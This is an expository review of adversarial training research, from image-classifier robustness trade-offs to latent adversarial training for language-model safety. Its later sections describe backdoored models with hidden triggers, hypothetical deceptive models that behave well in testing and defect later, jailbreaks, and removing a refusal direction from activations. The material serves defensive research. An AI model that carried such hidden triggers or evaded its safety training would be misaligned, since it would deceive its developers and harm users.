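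The theoretical claim comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. They constructed a distribution for which the trade-off is unavoidable. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is a random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. (This η is half the distance between the class means, not a budget for latent codes.)

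With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless because its mean is tiny compared with its standard deviation. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift this mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, making the weak features look like those of the other class. The strong feature hardly changes, but a classifier that uses it alone is right only 95% of the time.

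Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

when the budget is at least 2η. The reason lies in the 5% of inputs whose strong feature points to the wrong class. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four fifths of this 5% right by trusting the weak features over the strong one. After the attack, the other 95% of inputs look exactly like these exceptions from the opposite class. The classifier therefore gets at least four fifths of them wrong, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19%. More training data can't help, because the bound applies to every possible classifier.

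In their experiments on real images, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when training images were few, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when the training set was large. Stutz and colleagues also found that clean accuracy fell, but they attribute this to a harder learning problem, in which the network has to learn noise patterns away from the manifold as well as the task. On FONTS, adversarial training on pixels needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images as ordinary training to reach the same clean accuracy.

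Their main objection to the theorem is that the attack changes the most likely label. In the example, suppose an input has y = +1 and x₁ = +1, and the attack has moved the average of its weak features to −0.03. The strong feature gives odds of 19 to 1 for +1, but the weak features together give odds of e¹⁸, or about 66 million, to 1 for −1. Under the distribution, the altered input almost certainly belongs to class −1, so a classifier that answers −1 is correct, and the input is not an adversarial example by Stutz and colleagues' definition.

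The disagreement is about what determines the true label. If the distribution determines it, the attack in the theorem changes the true class. If human judgement does, the label could stay the same, because people might not notice a change of 0.06 in features that vary by about 1. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that classifiers may get some of their accuracy from features that people ignore, and that robust training stops classifiers from using them. Stutz and colleagues acknowledge that their objection depends on their definition.

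Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, asked whether real datasets resemble the theorem's distribution, where the classes overlap. They measured the smallest infinity-norm distance between training images from different classes. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual budget of 0.031. On SVHN it was 0.094, about three times the budget, after they removed three duplicate or very noisy images. They also proved that if all images of different classes are at least 2r apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that withstands every change smaller than r. This classifier assigns each image to the nearest class.

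The measurement is a weak test of whether classes overlap. Two inputs with thousands of features almost always differ a lot in at least one of them, and the infinity norm counts only the largest difference. Even a large finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would pass the test easily, even though the distribution's classes overlap. Yang and colleagues recognise that distances in a sample do not prove that the classes are separated in the underlying distribution. Their proof also shows only that a robust and accurate classifier exists. It assumes access to every possible image of each class, whereas training uses only a small sample.

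Their experiments suggest that the practical obstacle is generalisation. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under ten-step PGD, its accuracy was about 50 points lower on test images than on training images. Adding dropout to TRADES raised test accuracy under attack from 48.58% to 52.32% and clean accuracy from 84.46% to 84.69%, still below the 93.81% that an ordinary network scored on clean images. Later results suggest that much of the gap comes from limited data and training methods. In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a robust vision transformer, largely on generated images, that is more accurate on clean images than that ordinary network.

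### Photographs on a StyleGAN manifold

The VAE-GANs had worked best on simple images of letters and digits. Lin and colleagues wanted to test on-manifold training on photographs, without the errors that come from approximating the manifold. They trained StyleGAN, a generator of realistic images, on 69,480 ImageNet photographs from ten broad classes. For each photograph, they searched for the code whose decoded image looked most like it, and replaced the photograph with that image. Every image in the resulting dataset, On-Manifold ImageNet, is an exact output of the generator, so its code is known.

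They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on these images with a pixel budget of 4/255, a latent budget of 0.02, or both. The table gives accuracy on 7,200 test images projected in the same way. Both attacks use 50 steps of PGD.

| Training | Clean | Attack on pixels | Attack on latent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| Pixels, five-step PGD | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent code, one-step FGSM | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
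| Latent code, five-step PGD | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both, five-step PGD | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

Training on the latent code raised clean accuracy by 3.4 points with PGD and by 6.1 with FGSM, while training on pixels lowered it by 1.4. Each kind of training protected mainly against the attack it used. The network that best resisted latent attacks was less accurate on clean images than the one trained with the weaker FGSM search, so on-manifold robustness and clean accuracy did not rise together, although they had on FONTS.

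One possible reason is that some altered images changed class. Lin and colleagues used one generator for all ten classes, which had caused problems for Stutz and colleagues, and only the small latent budget limited how often images changed class. A stronger search would find more images near or beyond the true boundary between classes.

The last row of the table is dual manifold adversarial training, which adds the two losses:

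max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(G(w) + δ), y) + max over ‖λ‖∞ ≤ η of L(f(G(w + λ)), y)

Here w is the image's StyleGAN code, δ is a change to the pixels and λ is a change to the code. Each training step searches for both changes, and the search for λ has to run through the generator. The network trained this way kept almost all the pixel robustness of pixel training and most of the clean-accuracy gain of latent training. Under the strongest of three pixel attacks on each image, its accuracy was 36.66%, compared with 38.80% for pixel training alone.

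Lin and colleagues also tested the networks against attacks that none of them had been trained on. The fog and snow attacks add weather effects, arranged to do the most harm. The elastic attack bends the image, and the Gabor attack adds striped patterns. The JPEG attack alters the values that a JPEG file stores. The last column shows a pixel attack whose size is limited in the 2-norm.

| Training | Fog | Snow | Elastic | Gabor | JPEG | 2-norm |
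|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 19.76% | 46.39% | 50.32% | 50.43% | 10.23% | 41.98% |
| Latent code, PGD | 22.39% | 28.38% | 48.74% | 5.19% | 0.49% | 5.92% |
| Both | 31.78% | 51.19% | 56.09% | 51.61% | 14.31% | 51.36% |

Dual training did best against all six attacks. Its gain over pixel training was largest against fog (12.0 points) and smallest against Gabor (1.2). Latent training alone gave some protection against fog and bending, which change large regions smoothly, and very little against fine patterns. When Lin and colleagues built dual training on TRADES instead, accuracy rose from 18.14% to 30.64% against fog, but fell by about a point each against snow and Gabor and from 46.06% to 42.57% under 50-step PGD.

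The networks also classified the original test photographs, which need not lie on the manifold. Clean accuracy was 67.21% after ordinary training, 71.08% after pixel training and 74.72% after dual training. Under 50-step PGD, accuracy was 2.7 points lower after dual training than after pixel training. However, every network in this comparison had been trained on projected images, which put the ordinary one at a disadvantage it would not have in practice. A network trained on the original photographs would be a fairer baseline for the gain in clean accuracy.

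### Other generators and a flat approximation

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with generators that take the class as an input. Its ImageNet figures come from Lin and colleagues' experiment, not a replication. Both attacks in the table use PGD.

| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, pixels | MNIST, latent | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, pixels | CIFAR-10, latent |
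|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Pixels | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Latent code | 98.63% | 2.11% | 96.78% | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Both | 98.45% | 95.70% | 96.03% | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

The evidence supports the separation between the two kinds of robustness and the benefit of combining them, but not the gain in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, latent training lowered clean accuracy by almost 13 points, more than pixel training did. Stutz and colleagues' results suggest that this happens because the benefit depends on how well the generator fits the data. Lin and colleagues had avoided this problem by testing mainly on images that their generator could reproduce exactly.

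In a test that needed no generator, Xiao and colleagues computed the directions in pixel space along which the images of each class vary most and least, then restricted a 2-norm attack to some of them. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 12% when the attack used only the 500 directions of greatest variation, 22% with the 500 of least variation, and 5.27% with all 3,072. Attacks can therefore succeed without the directions in which the data hardly vary. But a flat space only crudely approximates the manifold, because moving far along one of its directions can also produce unrealistic images.

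They report a similar test on an adversarially trained network, but the figures are hard to interpret. Accuracy was 58.74% and 66.43% under restricted attacks and 73.22% under the unrestricted attack. With equal budgets, an unrestricted attack can use any perturbation that a restricted one can, so either the budgets differed or the unrestricted search failed to find the best perturbations. Their text also gives 58.74% as the accuracy for the directions of least variation, which contradicts their conclusion that attacks along the manifold are stronger.

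A simplified theoretical model helps explain why the two kinds of training protect against different attacks. Xiao and colleagues let the data follow a Gaussian distribution and worked out what adversarial training does to the variance that the model learns in each direction. For training with a pixel budget, a true variance λ grows by the factor

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ))

where L is smaller for larger budgets. With L = 10, a variance of 1 grows by a factor of 1.2, but a variance of 0.01 grows by a factor of 13.7. Pixel training thus prepares the model mainly for changes in directions where the data vary little. For latent training on data that lie exactly on the manifold, the factor is the same for every direction along the manifold, and the variance in other directions stays at zero. Xiao and colleagues saw matching patterns in adversarial images from networks trained on MNIST and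 CIFAR-10.

### A dataset with computable labels

In most of these experiments, a successful latent attack might have changed the true label. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) built a dataset called Squiggles, in which a program can always compute the label. Each image shows a curve on a 60 by 60 pixel grid, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. The latent code determines the curve, so they could recompute the correct answer after changing the code.

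A ResNet-34 trained on about 66 million images, each used only once, classified 98.75% of test images correctly. The most effective latent attack, scored against the recomputed labels, lowered accuracy only to 94.8%. Larger changes to the code did less harm because they often moved the curve to a shape that was easier to classify. A pixel attack with a 2-norm budget of 0.15, small enough that the changes are hard to see, lowered accuracy to 12.86%.

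The ordinary networks of Lin and colleagues and of Xiao and colleagues scored below 4% on photographs under latent attack. Squiggles has recomputed labels, far more training images and much simpler pictures, and any of these differences could explain the higher accuracy. More training images did raise the same network's clean accuracy, from 89.35% with about 32,800 images to 97.95% with two million.

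The remaining latent errors were mostly on hard images. Kindermans and Staats estimated an image's difficulty by how far its latent code had to move before the true label changed. The label changed within the smallest distance they tried for about 6% of all test images, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. Images misclassified after a latent attack were also closer than average to a label change, while those misclassified after a pixel attack were no closer than average, and their correct label was often obvious to a person.

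These findings support Stutz and colleagues' view that on-manifold errors are ordinary test errors, and that more data reduces them without removing the weakness to pixel attacks. However, Kindermans and Staats criticise the assumption that each class has its own separate manifold. A handwritten 1 can be indistinguishable from a 7, so real classes can meet. The assumption leaves out the boundary between classes, where most of the Squiggles errors occurred.

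Kindermans and Staats also tried to put pixel attacks on the manifold by adding random noise to every training image, so that slightly altered images became part of the training distribution. Accuracy under the pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, but the attack's budget of 0.15 was less than a third of the usual 2-norm budget on CIFAR-10. When the images were enlarged to 120 by 120 pixels, with the same average change per pixel, accuracy under attack fell to 88.52%. They do not expect the defence to keep working as images get larger. A larger image needs a larger budget for the same change per pixel, and they argue that the volume around the manifold grows exponentially with the size of the attack, so training can need even more data to cover it.

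### Diffusion models

Stutz and colleagues expected on-manifold training to become more useful as generative models improved. Diffusion models now produce much more realistic images than VAE-GANs, and researchers have used them widely to attack classifiers. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces this work to DiffAttack, which runs the generation process backwards to find a code for an image, then changes the code along the gradient of the classifier's loss, with an extra term to preserve the image's structure. A later attack runs PGD on the codes of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. The survey reports that the resulting images fool other networks much more often than those from earlier attacks without a pixel budget.

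*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) skips the slow generation process. Stable Diffusion works on compressed images, which a decoder turns into pixels. The attack changes the compressed image directly. The decoder tends to produce smooth changes that extend over neighbouring pixels, and these transfer well between classifiers.

Researchers training classifiers have mostly used diffusion models to generate extra images. In 2026, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to bring its activations closer to those of a diffusion model, and found that the diffusion model's activations were themselves partly robust. Neither approach searches for adversarial latent codes.

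Zhou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection*, used such a search to train classifiers that separate real photographs from AI-generated images. Such detectors often fail on images from generators not used in their training. Zhou and colleagues suspected that detectors rely on traces of the random noise from which a diffusion model starts. They kept the text prompt and the generator fixed and changed only this noise, for up to 100 gradient steps, until the detector classified the image as a real photograph. The attack succeeded for all 1,000 prompts, often within about ten steps.

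This task solves the label problem, because every image from the generator is AI-generated whatever it shows. Zhou and colleagues added 6,000 of the deceptive images to the training set with the label "fake". The retrained detectors did significantly better on images from other generators, including newer ones such as Flux.1 and Stable Diffusion 3. Stutz and colleagues would predict better generalisation, though here it extended to new sources of images and not just to new images from the same source.

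The search set no fixed limit on how much the noise could change, so after many steps the noise may no longer resemble a typical Gaussian sample. The generator would then produce images that it would almost never produce in normal use. Zhou and colleagues inspected the images and found them coherent and faithful to the prompts, but an image can look normal and still be very improbable under the generator's distribution.

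## What AI safety research took from this work

Vision researchers worried about images with small changes to the pixels, which an attack such as PGD can produce on demand. Some AI safety researchers worry about inputs that developers can't produce, or even describe, before a system is in use. For example, a language model might behave well in every test and then act differently when a certain phrase or event appears in its input. Adversarial training on inputs can correct this only if the attack finds the trigger. Perturbing hidden activations might avoid this problem, because the internal state that leads to the failure may be easier to reach than the input that causes it.

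### Relaxed adversarial training

Safety researchers usually cite the proposal in Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), which came out of research at OpenAI and credits the basic idea to Paul Christiano, his mentor there. The proposal aims for a model that always behaves acceptably, a weaker requirement than always performing well. Honest mistakes and doing nothing useful are acceptable, but deceiving the developers is not.

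Hubinger uses an example of Christiano's to explain why a search over inputs may fail. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number with two large prime factors that nobody has published. Suppose a model behaves well unless its input contains those factors. An adversary would need to factor the number to supply an input that triggers the bad behavior, so the failure would never appear in training. If someone published the factors years later, the deployed model would start to misbehave.

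The relaxation is to accept a description of the input, such as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048", in place of the input itself. Let C(M, x) mean that model M behaves unacceptably on input x, and let α be a description that x may or may not fit. Hubinger approximates the chance of unacceptable behaviour as

P(C(M, x)) ≈ max over α of P(α(x)) · P(C(M, x) | α(x))

where x comes from the inputs that the model will meet in use. If one such input in a million contains the factors and the model always misbehaves on it, the product for this description is 0.000001 × 1. Training can penalise the model by that amount although nobody has factored the number.

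Hubinger relies on an overseer, such as a human who can consult the model itself, to estimate the two probabilities. The overseer must predict how the model would behave on an input that nobody can run, which requires understanding the model's internal workings in detail. Hubinger therefore concludes that transparency is the core problem and that the proposal has little chance without it.

This proposal and the vision work seem to have arisen separately. Hubinger does not discuss the papers on perturbing hidden layers, and the adversary in the proposal produces a description, not a change to activations. Kumari and colleagues had introduced the name "latent adversarial training" four months earlier, but for a method of resisting pixel attacks. Safety researchers had been considering an adversary with control over part of a model's internal computation since at least early 2018. They clearly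 took adversarial training itself from vision research.

### Switching on a failure from inside

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) turned the idea into a procedure much like the one in the vision papers, again without mentioning them. The model processes an input, an adversary changes some of its activations to raise the loss, and the optimiser updates the weights with that change held fixed. The adversary could follow the gradient of the loss at each activation, or try random changes and keep those that raise the loss.

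In the RSA-2048 example, this adversary does not need the factors. If a unit in the middle of the network turns the bad behaviour on, the adversary can raise that unit's activation directly. The failure then raises the loss during training, so the optimiser can correct it.

An adversary without limits would always win, because it could make a language model produce any word by changing the last layer. Jermyn suggests keeping the adversary out of the last few layers, letting it change no more than about a tenth of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

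Capping the change to each activation recreates a problem from the first image experiments. Suppose the unit's activation is 0 on ordinary inputs and 100 when the factors appear, and the bad behaviour starts above 50. An adversary that can change each activation by at most 5 can't trigger the bad behaviour by changing that unit. It would have to find small changes in earlier layers that add up to the trigger. One reader of Jermyn's post objected that this might be as hard as factoring the number, and proposed limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could concentrate it all on one unit.

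Other readers asked whether this training would remove the switch or only hide it. Any change to the weights that defeats the adversary lowers the loss, including one that scrambles the switch and spreads it over many units. Jermyn agreed that the training could hide the switch this way. He did not expect the method to make a model safe once it had become robustly deceptive, so he wanted to use it from the start of training.

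*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* brought the two lines of work together. Casper and colleagues cite Sankaranarayanan, Kumari, Park and others for earlier uses of the method, and thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts on it.

### Eight trojans in an image classifier

Casper and colleagues used trojans, also called backdoors, to test whether adversarial training on hidden layers protects against failures that developers have not foreseen. A trojan is a hidden rule that a network learns from tampered training data, such as "if this patch is in the picture, answer 'goldfish'". It can stand in for an unforeseen failure because the researchers who plant it know its trigger and can keep that trigger out of the defence.

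The image experiment had three stages:

1. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, some of which they had altered or relabelled to implant eight trojans. Four triggers were patches of 64 by 64 pixels, and four were natural features that some photographs already contained. Each trigger led to a randomly chosen wrong label.
2. They fine-tuned the network for one more epoch on clean training images, using PGD on the pixels, PGD on a hidden layer (LAT) or random perturbations of the hidden layer with the same norm as in LAT.
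3. They measured accuracy on clean test images, on images altered by 18 attacks that the training had not used, and on images with the triggers.

Casper and colleagues took the 18 attacks from a collection of 20 by Kaufmann and colleagues, leaving out FGSM and PGD because these two are too similar to the attack used in pixel training. The 18 are of the same kind as the fog and snow attacks that Lin and colleagues used.

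The researchers ran each method several times with different budgets, which the paper describes only as varying, and saved several checkpoints from each run. They then plotted each checkpoint's change in clean accuracy against its change in accuracy under attack. The best trade-offs form a curve called the Pareto frontier. A checkpoint lies on it if no other checkpoint does better on one measure without doing worse on the other.

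LAT produced every point on the frontiers, for the held-out attacks and for both kinds of trojan. Casper and colleagues summarise the advantage by the area under each curve. Compared with pixel training, LAT improved this area by 68% more for both the held-out attacks and the patch trojans, and by 1.5% more for the natural-feature trojans.

These percentages compare two improvements and are not gains in accuracy. If pixel training had enlarged the area from 1.00 to 1.10, a 68% greater improvement would enlarge it to 1.168, and a 1.5% greater improvement only to 1.1015. The result on natural features was weak, possibly because ordinary classification depends on recognising those features but not patches.

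### How much the image result supports

The experiment supports a limited version of the claim. LAT weakened patch trojans without using any examples of the triggers. Random perturbations of the same size weakened them less, so the search for harmful directions contributed to the effect. Several details of the design make it hard to draw a stronger conclusion.

One is the choice of layer. LAT perturbed the output of the last residual block. In a standard ResNet-50 with images of 224 by 224 pixels, this output has 2,048 channels of 7 by 7 activations, and only two operations follow. The network averages each channel over its 49 positions, then computes each class score as a weighted sum of the averages. With a for the activations, W for the weights and b for the added constants, a perturbation δ gives

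scores(a + δ) = W · mean(a + δ) + b = scores(a) + W · mean(δ)

A perturbation this close to the output only adds an amount to each class score. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range found in the batch, which can reduce that amount. They had hoped latent attacks would activate the circuitry behind a failure without needing its trigger, but almost no circuitry is left to activate at this depth. Jermyn had wanted to keep the adversary away from the last few layers for a related reason.

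Training against the attack can still weaken a trojan here. If some channels respond to a patch and have large weights towards the wrong label, the attack can do a lot of damage by raising those channels, so training will reduce the weights. But this breaks only the last connection between the trigger and the label, so it is weak evidence about whether LAT can find a feature in the middle of a network that activates the trojan.

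Casper and colleagues also chose the layer by comparing how well each option performed on clean inputs and under attack. They warn that latent adversarial training in the wrong layer can do worse than ordinary adversarial training. If the comparison used the held-out attacks or the triggers, they chose the layer using information that developers would not have about an unforeseen failure.

Pixel training was also a weak baseline. Most checkpoints from most of its runs were less accurate under the held-out attacks than the network was before this training. Kaufmann and colleagues had found that pixel training can improve resistance to these attacks, and it did in a few of the runs here. A single epoch may be too short for pixel training to help, so the 68% could shrink with longer training.

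Finally, the trojans that Casper and colleagues planted by tampering with data are simple failures, each with a fixed trigger and a fixed response. A model that recognises when it is being tested and changes its behaviour would be a much harder case, and the image experiment included nothing comparable.

### Perturbing word embeddings in BERT-era models

The method reached language models partly through work unrelated to safety. After Miyato and colleagues perturbed word embeddings in an LSTM, researchers did the same with BERT and similar models. These transformers learn from large amounts of unlabelled text and then need only brief fine-tuning for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning datasets are often small, so a regulariser such as adversarial training is useful.

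Zhu and colleagues introduced FreeLB in 2019. For each batch, it takes several gradient steps on the embeddings to raise the loss. Each backward pass also computes gradients for the weights, and FreeLB averages these over all the steps before updating the weights. Like Free-AT for images, it uses every pass to help train the weights. FreeLB raised the average test score of BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4. For the larger and stronger RoBERTa-large, the score rose from 88.5 to 88.8.

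In the same year, Jiang and colleagues published SMART, which applies a form of virtual adversarial training to the embeddings. It also penalizes updates that change the model's predictions too much. This protects what the model learned before fine-tuning.

The scaling problem also recurred in this research. Casper and colleagues note that some of these methods perturb embeddings inside a normalisation layer, as Miyato and colleagues did, but many others use a plain norm, which ignores differences in scale between activations.

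All these methods perturb only the embeddings, the first layer of the model. Later work on language models adds perturbations deeper in the transformer, to the residual stream. This is a running vector for each token (a word or part of a word), to which each layer adds its output.

### Mixed results in the first text experiments

Casper and colleagues repeated their comparison on two language models. Text has no pixels to adjust by small amounts, so they replaced pixel training with training on perturbed embeddings.

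The smaller model, DeBERTa-v3-large, had to recognise descriptions of people being injured. Each of its eight trojans was one mislabelled example, repeated 250 times in the training data. LAT at layer 3 of 24 improved the area under the trade-off curve more than embedding perturbations did, by 1.1% for adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% for trojans. LAT led only in the middle of the curve, where clean and robust performance are most evenly balanced.

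The larger model was Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot with 7 billion weights. Casper and colleagues first trained it on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable texts, together with eight trojans in which a keyword such as "alpha" led to a nonsense sentence. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable texts with each method. For latent adversarial training (LAT), they perturbed layer 4 of 32. A method did well if the model had a low loss on desirable text and a high loss on the undesirable text and the trojans, which meant it had forgotten them.

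The experiments used two datasets and the same trojans. Latent adversarial training (LAT) removed trojans better than embedding perturbations did on Anthropic-HH, which contains preferred and rejected chatbot answers, but worse on BeaverTails, which contains harmless and harmful answers. LAT was better at making models forget undesirable text on BeaverTails. On Anthropic-HH, the loss on preferred and rejected answers rose and fell together under every method, probably because the two kinds of answer were so similar.

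In some runs, fine-tuning on clean text with LAT, embedding perturbations or random noise strengthened the trojans. A developer who didn't know the trigger would have no direct way to notice this. The text results therefore give much weaker support than the image results to the claim that LAT protects against unforeseen failures.

### Targeted attacks in large language models

The LAT attack in these experiments was untargeted, meaning that it raised the loss in any way it could. Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a specific goal. For a harmful request, it perturbs the residual stream to make a harmful answer more likely:

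δ* = the δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises L(g(h(x) + δ), harmful answer)

Training then makes a safe answer more likely even when δ* is applied. The vision methods had used only the correct label, and their attacks moved away from it in whatever direction increased the loss most. Weng and colleagues later used targeted perturbations in vision-language models too.

Targeting requires developers to specify which behaviour they want to prevent, although they still don't need the input that triggers it. This suits jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training, because developers know what a harmful answer looks like but can't list all the prompts that might produce one. Targeting is less useful against failures that nobody has thought of.

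Sheshadri and colleagues report improvements on three problems:

- Against jailbreaks, LAT did better than R2D2, a defence that trains on adversarial prompts, with orders of magnitude less computation.
- LAT greatly improved the removal of backdoors when the trigger was unknown and the developers had only a vague description of the bad response.
- It improved three methods of unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous or unwanted knowledge from a model. The models also needed substantially more examples to learn the removed material again.

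R2D2 takes a lot of computation because an attack on text has to try many discrete replacements for each token, while an attack on activations can follow the gradient. Park and Lee had also perturbed hidden layers to save computation, but they could have used PGD on the pixels instead, and text has no equally direct gradient attack on the input.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) compares how LAT, ordinary safety fine-tuning and adversarial training on embeddings affect a model's internal representation of refusal. It takes the differences between the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then uses singular value decomposition to measure how much of their variation a few directions account for. In Llama 2 7B, the first two directions accounted for about 75% of the variation after LAT, more than after the other two methods.

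An attacker with access to a model's activations can try to stop it from refusing by removing a direction in them that represents refusal. The model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT) resisted better when the direction came from one of the other models, but it was more vulnerable than they were when the direction came from its own activations. Training against small perturbations had made refusal more orderly, which also made it easier to find and remove.

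### What carried over to language models

The technique itself needed few changes. The table compares how researchers have used its main parts.

| Part of the method | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Search | One or more gradient steps on activations | PGD on embeddings or the residual stream |
| Layer | From the first convolution to the last block | Early layers best in Casper's tests |
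| Budget | Fixed, or scaled to the activations | Fixed, or scaled to the activations |
| Ordinary data | Clean images, often in the same loss | Ordinary text or dialogue alongside the harmful examples |

Researchers still use trial and error to choose which layer to perturb, and no rule from the vision work predicts the best layer in a transformer. Casper and colleagues tried many layers of DeBERTa, setting the perturbation budget to the same proportion of the activations' norm at each one, and found that most early layers worked fairly well. They perturbed the last block of their ResNet-50, whereas Park and Lee had to perturb the first two groups of layers to keep FGSM training from collapsing.

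Scaling the budget made less difference than the early experiments suggested. Casper and colleagues gave each activation a budget proportional to its standard deviation across the batch, with a minimum for activations that hardly vary, and found no clear difference from a plain norm in any of their tasks. But their fine-tuning was short, so the activations had little time to grow. Scaling may matter more in long training runs.

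Gains in ordinary accuracy carried over less easily. Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa had gained up to three points in image classifiers that overfitted badly without the perturbations. FreeLB gained 1.1 points on BERT-base and 0.3 on RoBERTa-large, which had less room to improve. With chatbots, the concern is usually how much ability the model loses, so Weng and colleagues mixed ordinary examples with the harmful ones.

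Resistance to attacks on the input also needs new evidence. For images, a large enough perturbation budget in the hidden layers covers every change in the activations that a pixel attack can cause. Casper and colleagues similarly call latent attacks a relaxation of input attacks and suggest that latent adversarial training (LAT) might therefore offer stronger assurances. In the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, Casper compares testing a model under such attacks to designing a building for five times its maximum load.

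The containment argument fails for text. A jailbreak may rewrite a request completely or add several paragraphs to it. The residual stream holds one vector per token, so a 20-token request has 20 vectors at each layer and a 300-token jailbreak has 300. One set can't be subtracted from the other, so no budget around the original request contains the jailbreak. Even if an attacker only replaces words and keeps the length the same, the activations may shift by far more than any budget used in training. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks in their 2024 experiments, so the evidence that LAT helps against jailbreaks comes from later tests with actual prompts, such as those by Sheshadri and colleagues.
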